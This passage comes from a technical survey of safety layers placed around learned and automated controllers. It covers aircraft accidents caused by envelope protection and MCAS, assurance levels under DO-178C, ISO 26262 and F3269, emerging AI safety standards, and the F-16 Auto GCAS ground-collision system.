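A safety filter can also invalidate its own bound by changing how the machine behaves. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that the calibration data may contain no recovery actions. Hard braking tilts a car's camera, for example, so a bound fitted to normal driving may be least reliable when the filter intervenes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop: updating the safety margins changes the machines' behaviour, which changes the errors the margins were meant to cover. Wan and colleagues also warn that a bound calibrated with one learned controller doesn't automatically hold for others, which removes much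 of the benefit of separating the safety argument from the controller.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests switching to a more cautious filter when perception or prediction seems unreliable, which requires the monitor to recognise that something is wrong. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, finds that methods for switching to a backup when vision fails typically assume that the system can detect the fault instantly. That may be realistic for a covered camera, but when a network overlooks a pedestrian in an otherwise normal image, there may be no sign of a fault.

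## Aircraft accidents caused by protective automation

Bad data or a bad assumption can make a safety layer miss a pedestrian, but it can also make one intervene when it should not. The best-documented false interventions come from airliners whose automatic systems forced the nose down or raised engine thrust at the wrong moment. Engineers designed the behaviour of all these systems, rather than training it from data, so the accidents are evidence about safety layers in general and not about machine learning.

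### What envelope protection does

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Envelope protection is software in the flight control computers that keeps the aircraft within that range, whatever the pilot commands. The most important measurement in these accidents is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the wing stalls. Small vanes on the outside of the nose measure the angle of attack.

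On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Their stall protection takes over when the angle of attack passes a threshold somewhat below the stall angle. Pulling the stick fully back then gives the largest angle the computers allow, and the pilot can't use the stick to exceed it. The threshold falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. The computers drop the protection when their sensors disagree too much, a state Airbus calls alternate law. Boeing gave its 777 softer limits, which pilots can exceed by pulling harder.

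Two of the systems below are not envelope protection in this strict sense, but both moved the controls for safety reasons without a command from the pilot. One restored engine thrust after an engine failure, and the other, MCAS, changed how the Boeing 737 MAX handled at high angles of attack.

### Qantas 72: false readings 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to the way the flight control computers processed the angle of attack, in ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011):

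1. The computers compared the values from all three units.
2. If the values agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2.
3. If unit 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
4. If another false spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, it could get through, and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Within three minutes it dived again, less steeply. The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough information to reject the false readings.

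Airbus redesigned the processing, and the maker of the air data unit improved its self-test. The unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, which had happened only three times in 128 million hours of operation. Nobody established what had triggered the false readings.

The protection was reliable by the usual standards. The flaw had affected a flight path only this once in 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB found was within the certification limit for an event of that severity. Reviews, safety assessments and simulations in the early 1990s had not revealed the flaw, mainly because nobody had fully considered frequent spikes from one unit.

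### The Lufthansa A321: two wrong sensors against one

Three sensors protect against one bad reading only if the other two are correct. On 5 November 2014, soon after a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao for Munich, one of its angle-of-attack sensors stuck at 4.2 degrees, and about a minute later a second stuck at 4.6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The third sensor still worked, but the computers used the readings from the other two because they agreed.

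An angle of 4 degrees is harmless at low speed. But as the aircraft climbed and flew closer to the speed of sound, the threshold fell below the stuck readings, and the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet, according to a summary of the German investigators' interim report, BFU (2015). The BFU found that the crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 feet.

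Diving makes this fault worse, because the aircraft speeds up and the threshold falls further. According to an operations bulletin that pilots quoted in the forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent in the worst case.

The crew had to keep pulling the nose up while maintenance staff on the ground looked for the cause. According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*, the staff first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which had the working sensor, but this had no effect. About 12 minutes later they identified the stuck sensors and suggested switching off unit 2. The two remaining sensors then disagreed, leaving no majority, and the computers immediately turned off the protection. According to the BFU summary, however, the crew switched off two units, not one. Europe's aviation regulator then ordered a procedure for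 switching off two of the three units if this happened again.

### Iberia 1456: a real gust just above the runway

An Iberia A320's angle-of-attack protection activated without a sensor fault during a landing at Bilbao on 7 February 2001. Strong gusts abruptly changed the angle of attack while the pilots were making large, rapid stick movements to counter them, and this combination triggered the protection, according to the synopsis in RVS's *IB 1456 hard landing, A320, Bilbao airport, Spain, February 2001*, published alongside the official Spanish report. The pilots tried to abandon the landing and climb away, but the protection lowered the nose and the aircraft hit the runway hard.

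SKYbrary's *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* reports that the aircraft suffered severe structural damage and that 25 of the 143 people on board were hurt in the evacuation, one of them seriously. The downdraft struck at about 50 feet, according to FlightGlobal, leaving no height to recover. At 5,000 feet, lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall because the aircraft can trade height for speed.

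Airbus concluded that the protection was too sensitive to sudden changes in angle combined with rapid stick movements, and changed the software. It had modified the same protection once before.

### Scandinavian 751: more thrust for a damaged engine

On 27 December 1991 a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged the fans of both engines. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down. Pilots normally stop a surge by reducing thrust.

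A system called automatic thrust restoration (ATR) did the opposite. Many airlines reduced thrust sharply after take-off to limit noise, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, and ATR was there to add thrust if an engine failed during such a climb. It compared two measurements from each engine, as Sweden's accident board describes in SHK's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993):

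| Measurement | Left engine | Right engine | Difference | Difference needed to activate ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure ratio, a measure of thrust | 1.943 | 1.657 | 0.286 | 0.25 |
| Fan speed | 97.9% | 78.5% | 19.4 points | 7 points |

The readings were correct, and the right engine was surging. But ATR worked through the autothrottle, which always moved both thrust levers together, so it increased thrust on both engines, including the surging one. The captain pulled the right lever back, but not far enough. The right engine broke up 51 seconds after its first surge. The left engine also began to surge and failed two seconds after the right one. The crew glided the aircraft into a field, where it broke into three pieces. All 129 people on board survived.

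SHK named SAS's inadequate procedures for removing ice as the cause and ATR as a contributing factor. SHK found that both engines would probably have kept running if the crew had reduced thrust enough on the right engine and the left engine had stayed at its original setting.

The pilots could have overridden the levers or disconnected the autothrottle with a switch, but neither they nor anyone else at SAS knew that ATR existed. The airline did not use the noise procedure, and the manuals described ATR under headings about that procedure and the autopilot. No warning light showed when ATR was active. The FAA had not foreseen that a surge could trigger it. After the accident, the FAA required new instructions for surges during take-off, in which the first step was to disconnect the autothrottle. SHK also recommended a way to turn ATR off.

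### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which affected its handling at high angles of attack. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

In 2012, when MCAS was meant only for high speeds, Boeing's engineers assessed what would happen if it activated by mistake. They gave this hazard the classification "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In March 2016 they extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The figures come from Indonesia's transport safety committee, in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019):

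| | 2012 | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest movement per activation at high speed | 0.6° | 0.65° |
| Largest movement per activation at low speed | Not used | 2.5° |
| Hazard classification | Major | Major |

Boeing reasoned that high speed was the more dangerous case and had barely changed. It also assumed that pilots would notice the movement, respond within three seconds and use the electric trim switches to return the stabilizer to its proper position. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one.

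This assumption mattered because the limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Pressing the trim switches reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, three activations would leave the stabilizer 3 degrees further nose-down, more than a single activation could move it.

A "major" classification did not require a fault tree or a systematic study of component failures, which could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but did not reproduce the false sensor reading or the other alarms it would cause. KNKT concluded that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, although a note in the same report describes a low-speed test that Boeing rated as minor.

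### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The plane's two flight computers took turns running MCAS, and each used the sensor on its own side without checking it against the other sensor, according to the pilot-run site Code7700.

In October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that was misaligned by 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and the captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. They landed safely, but did not report the continuous stall warning or the use of the switches, and mechanics did not find the faulty sensor.

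The next morning, 29 October, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air 610. The captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first activation but did not use the electric trim until MCAS had moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds. The crew never used the cutout switches. Near the end, a pilot would have had to pull the column with 103 pounds of force, while the rules allowed at most 75, even for a short pull with both hands. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight manual and the pilots' training had not mentioned MCAS.

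According to Key.Aero, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Soon after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. This crew did use the cutout switches, but could not then turn the manual wheel that moves the stabilizer. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the wheel harder to turn.

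Investigators disagreed about how much of the blame belonged to the crew. Ethiopia's final report focused solely on MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB argued that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, and pointed out that Boeing had sent MCAS information to all operators four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, but that pilots had received only written instructions, without formal training. Better handling might have saved flight 302, but none of the three crews who faced a false MCAS activation responded as Boeing had assumed. It is unreasonable for a design to depend on a prompt and complete correction each time from pilots who are also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instruments.

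Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the control column alone. Pilots also have to train on it in a simulator.

### What the accidents have in common

| Flight | Sensor readings | What the designers had not allowed for | Crew's way of stopping it |
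|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | One of three units wrong | Spikes 1.2 seconds apart | None for about two seconds |
| Lufthansa A321 | Two of three sensors wrong | Two sensors stuck at similar values | Pulling back, then switching off air data |
| Iberia 1456 | Correct | Gusts and rapid stick movements near the ground | None in the time available |
| Scandinavian 751 | Correct | A surge that resembled an engine failure | A disconnect switch, but the crew did not know about ATR |
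| Lion Air 610 | The only sensor in use wrong | Repeated activations without full correction | Cutout switches, but the crew did not know about MCAS |
| Ethiopian 302 | The only sensor in use wrong | The same | Cutout switches, but the hand wheel would not turn |

Four of the six cases began with false readings. In the other two, the safety layer responded to a real event and made it worse, so better sensors would not have helped. In both fatal accidents, the system could act repeatedly until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up. Six cases are too few to show which cause matters most in general, but excessive authority is the clearest difference between the fatal accidents and the others.

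### Accidents that protection prevented

A successful intervention often leaves little trace, so a list of accidents makes protection look worse than it is. In one recorded case, an Air France A321 was approaching Paris in July 2012 when its speed fell without the crew noticing, and the stall protection activated. The aircraft landed without injuries or damage, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). Nobody can prove that it would have stalled without the protection, but low speed close to the ground is the danger the protection exists for.

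In January 2009 an A320 lost both engines to birds after leaving New York and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The aircraft's protection software let the captain pull the stick fully back without stalling, but it also kept the nose slightly lower than he wanted just before touchdown.

Faulty sensors can also stop protection from acting when it is needed. In November 2008, another Airbus, an A320, was on a test flight near Perpignan in France when two of its angle-of-attack sensors froze. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered them during a rinse of the aircraft three days earlier. The crew deliberately slowed down to test the stall protection. At low speed, the angle of attack that triggers the protection was above the frozen readings, so the protection did not act. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. The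 Lufthansa A321 had much the same fault at higher speed, where it caused a false intervention.

Airbus also publishes accident statistics by aircraft generation, which show that jets with fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection have a lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the generation before them. Protection is a plausible reason, but these jets also have more reliable engines, better displays and better warning systems, and the airlines that fly them may differ in training and maintenance. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from protection.

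### Limits on a safety layer's authority

A safety layer should have only as much authority as its task needs, and the limit should cover repeated actions as well as single ones. The 2.5-degree limit on MCAS covered only single activations. Stall protection, however, needs enough authority to overrule a pilot who is pulling back hard, so Airbus could not make it as weak as the redesigned MCAS without defeating much of its purpose.

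Where a warning is enough, it is usually safer than automatic intervention. KNKT lists 30 flights on Boeing aircraft between 2001 and 2018 in which the stick shaker activated. This device shakes the control column to warn of a stall but does not move the aircraft. In 29 of the flights, the crew returned, diverted or continued to their destination. The outcome of the other flight is unknown. Some of the warnings may have been correct, but even a false warning leaves the pilots in control.

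How much comparing sensors helps depends on how many there are. With two, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which, so the layer has to switch itself off. With three, the layer can reject a single bad sensor, but on the Lufthansa A321 two were stuck. Checking whether each sensor's readings changed during flight might have detected this, since the true angle of attack does not stay constant while an aircraft climbs and changes speed.

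Switching off a protection when its sensors disagree has its own dangers. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed and switched off the stall protection. The crew then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A designer has to decide whether losing the protection is safer than keeping it with doubtful data, and the answer can differ between cruise and landing.

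Pilots need to know that the safety layer exists and when it is acting, and they need a quick way to disengage it. Disengaging it should not disable other controls they need. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. At 50 feet above a runway, pilots have little time to use a switch, so the layer has to be right without human correction.

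Engineers need to analyse what happens when the protective layer acts wrongly as well as when it fails to act, since both count in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for total risk. For MCAS, the severity assigned to a wrong action mattered greatly, because FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. A fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day reaches 100,000 hours in 36 days. One failure a month may be tolerable if pilots can always handle it, but the "major" limit is 10,000 times too lenient for a failure that can bring down the aircraft. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever the layer's authority grows, and test it with the fault that would trigger the wrong action, including all the other alarms that fault would set off.

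## Safety standards that allow an unassured function under an assured monitor

Boeing's "major" classification of MCAS affected both the permitted failure rate and the amount of checking required, because safety standards base the amount of checking on the worst thing a failure could cause. Some standards let a manufacturer check one part less thoroughly if another part guards against its failures.

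### How the levels work

Aircraft makers give each function a development assurance level based on the severity of its failure. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, attaches a list of objectives to each level:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| None | E | 0 |

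At Level D, engineers mostly check the software's external behavior. From Level C upwards, they also have to check its internal design and code.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, has four safety integrity levels.

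### Why a trained network fits badly

At the stricter aviation assurance levels, engineers trace each requirement for the aircraft to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is suspicious because it might do something nobody asked for. Nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement in this way. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two bodies that write aerospace standards, describes the low-level design of a trained model as produced by the machine, with no direct trace to the function it serves.

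Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. In ordinary software, a branch that no test reaches is a gap in the testing. A typical network performs the same multiplications on every input, so a single image can exercise all of its code and still provide almost no evidence about how it will handle the next image.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite successful demonstrations of conventional methods up to Level C, including one with a network that classifies runway signs, but consider standard verification insufficient above that level.

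Their own work on simplified collision-avoidance systems shows an exception. A large table already lists the right advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, and the network compresses it. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and a second, small table stored the right answers for the rest. The combination is correct at every point on the grid, however badly the network was trained, because a worse network only needs a larger table of corrections. This method requires a complete list of right answers, which nobody has for camera images.

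### What F3269 requires

The standard written for runtime assurance is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it and its 2017 predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. A catalogue entry listed the 2021 edition as still active in June 2026. The standard was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, but it allows for use on crewed aircraft and ground systems.

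F3269 calls the unassured part the "complex function". This can be a trained network, a component bought from the car industry or a human pilot. Four assured parts surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data before any other assured part uses them.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- The switch passes on the output of exactly one source at a time.
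- The recovery function is the fallback controller. A design can have several.

The safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how rigorously engineers must develop these four parts. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the standard's second edition, explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the parts guarding the complex function must meet the assurance level that the function would have needed by itself. If the function's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback all have to meet Level A.

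Designers must also work out where the safety layer provides protection. F3269 defines this coverage as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of operating points where a particular recovery function provably keeps the aircraft safe, and each D_M is the set where a particular monitor provably detects misbehaviour. A point must belong to at least one D_RF and at least one D_M.

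Suppose a delivery drone has a parachute that works above 30 metres, a controlled landing that works below 10, and a monitor that is reliable above 5. The layer then covers heights from 5 to 10 metres and from 30 upwards. F3269 forbids relying on the layer outside its coverage, and the drone crosses the gap between 10 and 30 metres on every flight. The designer must therefore either add a recovery function that works in that gap or prevent the complex function from controlling the drone there.

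Other mandatory rules cover the delay from sensor input to completed recovery, sudden jolts when control switches, and failures of the safety parts themselves. But some advice that matters a great deal in practice is only recommended. Designers "should" set an acceptable false alarm rate, prevent rapid switching, and not use the safety layer to make up for a badly designed complex function.

In return, a manufacturer may be able to update the complex function after certification with little new paperwork. However, F3269 is a framework, and following it does not certify an aircraft. The manufacturer has to turn it into specific requirements for its own design and verify them. NASA has also published runtime assurance guidance, as Slagel and colleagues note.

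### Lower levels for one of two elements

Aviation had rules for dividing assurance between independent elements before F3269 existed. They are now in ARP4754B, SAE's 2023 guidelines for developing aircraft systems. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, the developer's two main options are to assign Level A to one and at least Level C to the other, or Level B to both. The lower level must still match the worst that an error in that function could do by itself. Independence covers both what the functions do and how they were developed, so two copies of the same program do not qualify. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations for applying the guidelines, but no regulatory requirements.

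ARP4754B is stricter than F3269, which allows the complex function to have no aviation assurance. For a catastrophic hazard, it requires the network to meet Level C even behind a Level A monitor.

ISO 26262 permits a wider split, called ASIL decomposition. A requirement at level D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. The last option is the closest to runtime assurance, because one element must meet level D in full and the other needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

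### A decomposition worked through

Take a car whose learned controller steers it on a motorway. One hazard is a sudden, sharp turn at speed. The injuries could be fatal, the situation is common and nobody could easily avoid the harm, so the hazard gets the highest rating in each category and the requirement gets ASIL D:

*Steering must never cause a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s².*

The engineers split it like this:

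1. The learned controller receives the requirement at QM(D). The letter in brackets records the original level.
2. A simple limiter between the controller and the steering motor receives the same requirement at D(D).
3. The limiter calculates the tightest permitted turn. Sideways acceleration is v²/R, where v is the speed and R the radius of the turn, so at 30 m/s the radius must be at least 300 metres.
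4. If the controller asks for a tighter turn, the limiter reduces the steering angle.
5. The engineers integrate and test the combination at ASIL D. The targets for random hardware failures also stay at the original level.

The limiter has to meet the requirement by itself, whatever the controller does. The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent, and ISO 26262 demands an analysis of dependent failures to show this. Engineers look for anything that could make both elements break the requirement, and for each plausible cause they must show that a safety measure controls it. For this car, the analysis might include:

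| Shared by both | How it could defeat the limiter | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed signal | A low reading makes a dangerous turn look safe | A second speed measurement from a different kind of sensor |
| Processor | The controller overwrites the limiter's memory or uses up its time | Separate chips, or tested barriers between the programs |
| Power supply | A voltage drop stops the limiter but not the motor | A motor that rejects commands when the limiter is off |
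| Requirement | The 3 m/s² limit is too high for a car towing a trailer | Review and vehicle tests by people who did not choose the limit |

The limiter's safety can depend on a single line of this table, such as the speed signal. If the signal reads 15 m/s when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the limiter permits a turn with a radius of 75 metres. The actual sideways acceleration is then 12 m/s², which is four times the limit and more than ordinary tyres can provide. Without a second measurement of speed, the limiter's ASIL D claim would be worthless in that situation, even if its software were perfect.

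### Documents written for AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates modern AI, recommends against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. It does not prohibit putting a conventional safety function around a learned controller.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI more directly. It sorts uses of AI by their role in safety, and AI technologies by how well existing standards can handle them. The most demanding category of use covers networks that carry out a safety function. The demands are lighter for a network outside the safety function, and how much lighter depends on whether it can still affect that function indirectly. Separating the network from the safety function and limiting its behaviour can therefore reduce what engineers have to prove about it. TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned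 TS 22440 as the successor that would add them.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024. It connects AI to ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and to ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without one. A network overlooking a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 treats monitors and redundancy as ways to reduce such risks alongside work on the network and its data, so adding a monitor does not remove the need for good training data.

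In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the aviation industry's own standard for machine learning as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. The two bodies had aimed to publish it in June, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, with a model that stays fixed in service, and only up to Level C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a later issue. EUROCAE expects to complete a report in mid-2027 on how the standard would need to change to cover it.

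This draft allows networks up to Level C, which is the minimum ARP4754B sets for a component paired with an independent Level A monitor. In principle, a network developed to Level C could therefore contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, as long as the monitor covered the hazard and no error in the network alone could cause anything worse than a "major" failure. That seems to be the most direct route for a network onto an airliner under these two documents, though regulators would still have to accept it.

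### The regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as classifying AI systems by level of authority and also by safety impact. The rules were not yet final in September 2026, when EASA still had to respond to public comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation.

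In its concept papers, which set out its thinking ahead of the rules, EASA asks for evidence about the network itself. Christensen and colleagues list limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data, and stable behaviour across all its intended conditions. EASA treats a monitor with a traditional backup as a way to reduce whatever risk remains. The June 2026 version extends to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

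The FAA has published less guidance that a manufacturer could comply with. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses. FAA staff have also worked on F3269. One of them, Mike Vukas, contributed an example in which a conventional recovery function guards an autopilot that keeps learning during flight. The pilot can disengage both.

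The US military has its own criteria, in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. The US Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns program offices that learned functions typically do not meet some of the handbook's expectations for software. Such functions may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and the advisory urges program offices to consult the airworthiness office early. It does not specify which architecture is acceptable.

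### A neural network against military airworthiness criteria

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tried to work out what such a tailored case would contain. They went through the handbook's sections on system safety and on computer systems and software, using an abstract design with a neural network behind a barrier-function filter.

The handbook assumes an argument of this form:

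controller verified ∧ vehicle verified ∴ vehicle safe

With a safety layer, the argument becomes

simpler controller properties verified ∧ safety layer verified ∧ simpler vehicle properties verified ∴ vehicle safe

Most of the relevant criteria did not need the new argument, because the handbook's usual methods were practical. Two did:

| Criterion | Why the network is a problem | Result with the filter |
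|---|---|---|
| 15.2.3, a plan for integrating and verifying all functions | Nobody can fully verify the network's control function | The argument can satisfy it, with no stated limitation |
| 14.3.3, evaluating software to eliminate its contribution to hazards | Nobody can check every hazardous command the network might give | Satisfied only for hazards that the filter's constraints prevent |

The result is partial because a filter enforces only the constraints it was designed for. A proof that it keeps two aircraft apart does not cover running out of fuel. A designer can add a fuel constraint, but then has to show that the filter can satisfy both constraints at once.

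The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence by the paper's count, including mathematical proofs, simulations, expert reviews and checks that the vehicle model is adequate. For each barrier function, somebody has to approve the safety constraint, justify the limits on wind and other disturbances, and examine the corner cases. That is a lot of work for a layer valued for its simplicity, but engineers can describe and finish it, unlike the work of assuring the network.

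Rowanhill and colleagues did not apply the argument to a real aircraft, and no authority approved it. They also left out important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their result is good evidence that the two criteria need not rule out a neural network, but weaker evidence that a whole aircraft would pass.

### Independence that nobody has shown

Manufacturers benefit greatly from declaring two elements independent, and the declaration is hard to test. ISO 26262 addresses this with an analysis of dependent failures, and aviation has a comparable common-cause analysis. Both help find shared wires, chips and power supplies, but they depend on people thinking of the right causes. They also produce a judgement that independence is "sufficient", without measuring how often both elements fail on the same hard case.

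F3269 is weaker here. Its system requirements don't include a common-cause analysis, so it relies on the aircraft's wider safety assessment for one. It also lets the input manager turn unassured data into assured data by checking that they are in range and consistent with known models of behaviour. These checks can catch a compass reading of 400 degrees, but they would not catch a learned perception system leaving out a pedestrian, because the remaining list of objects can still be consistent.

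### Hazards missing from the list

The motorway limiter prevents sharp turns, but it would let the car drift out of its lane. At a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², well within the limit, the car moves 2.25 metres in 1.5 seconds, which is enough to put much of it in the next lane. The limiter still meets its requirement, so someone has to list lane departure as a separate hazard and build a monitor for it. That monitor needs data on the lane's position.

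The standards address this with structured searches for hazards. Rowanhill and colleagues require an analysis of how each control action could be unsafe, and ISO 21448 calls for a search for scenarios that developers did not foresee. F3269 forbids operation outside the computed coverage, which helps with unusual states but not with a hazard that no monitor was meant to detect. None of these methods can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Conventional software has the same problem, but its requirements restrict what the controller does, while a learned controller may find a harmful action that no engineer would have designed.

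### A controller that needs the monitor too often

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that a conventional safety function turns many AI failures into reliability problems. If the AI misbehaves, the plant shuts down more often than it should, which costs money but harms nobody. They suggest keeping the independent safety function as it is and adding a second, less critical layer, a monitor that hands control from the AI to the plant's old controller before the safety function has to act. This requires building the monitor and showing that neither it nor the AI can interfere with the safety function.

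This works well for a plant that is safe when it stops, but less well for a car on a motorway or an aircraft near the ground.

Frequent demands also give the safety function more chances to fail. If it fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, one demand a year leads to an accident about once every 1,000 years, and 100 demands a year lead to an accident about once every ten years.

IEC 61508 has the firmest rules for an unassured controller under an assured monitor. If a manufacturer treats the controller as unrelated to safety, it can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and it needs data to support the rate it claims. The controller must also be independent of the safety function. If demands on the safety function come more than once a year, the standard generally rates it by dangerous failures per hour instead of per demand, because it is then in regular use.

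F3269 only advises against using runtime assurance to rescue a poor design, and it leaves the acceptable false alarm rate to the designer. A manufacturer could therefore meet every mandatory rule in the standard with a controller that depends on the fallback every few minutes. A regulator would need to ask separately for the intervention rate and for evidence that it will stay similar after the controller's next update.

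## Results from aircraft, cars and robots

The safety layer with the best service record is probably the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives when the pilot does not. Safety layers around learned controllers have much shorter service records.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up, concentrated too long on a target, or passed out in a hard turn and can't respond to a warning. These crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

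Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how the system works. It needs no additional sensors:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position and motion, and scans a stored map of terrain heights around its path. It keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the map to a simple profile.
2. It simulates a recovery in three phases. The aircraft first continues its present motion for a short delay, then rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then climbs in a straight line.
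3. When the simulated path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot flies the recovery until the aircraft is clear.

This is the same approach as model predictive shielding, so nobody has to compute a safe set for every mountain in advance. A fighter needs only one manoeuvre because it has plenty of thrust. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so they need at least three options, a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*.

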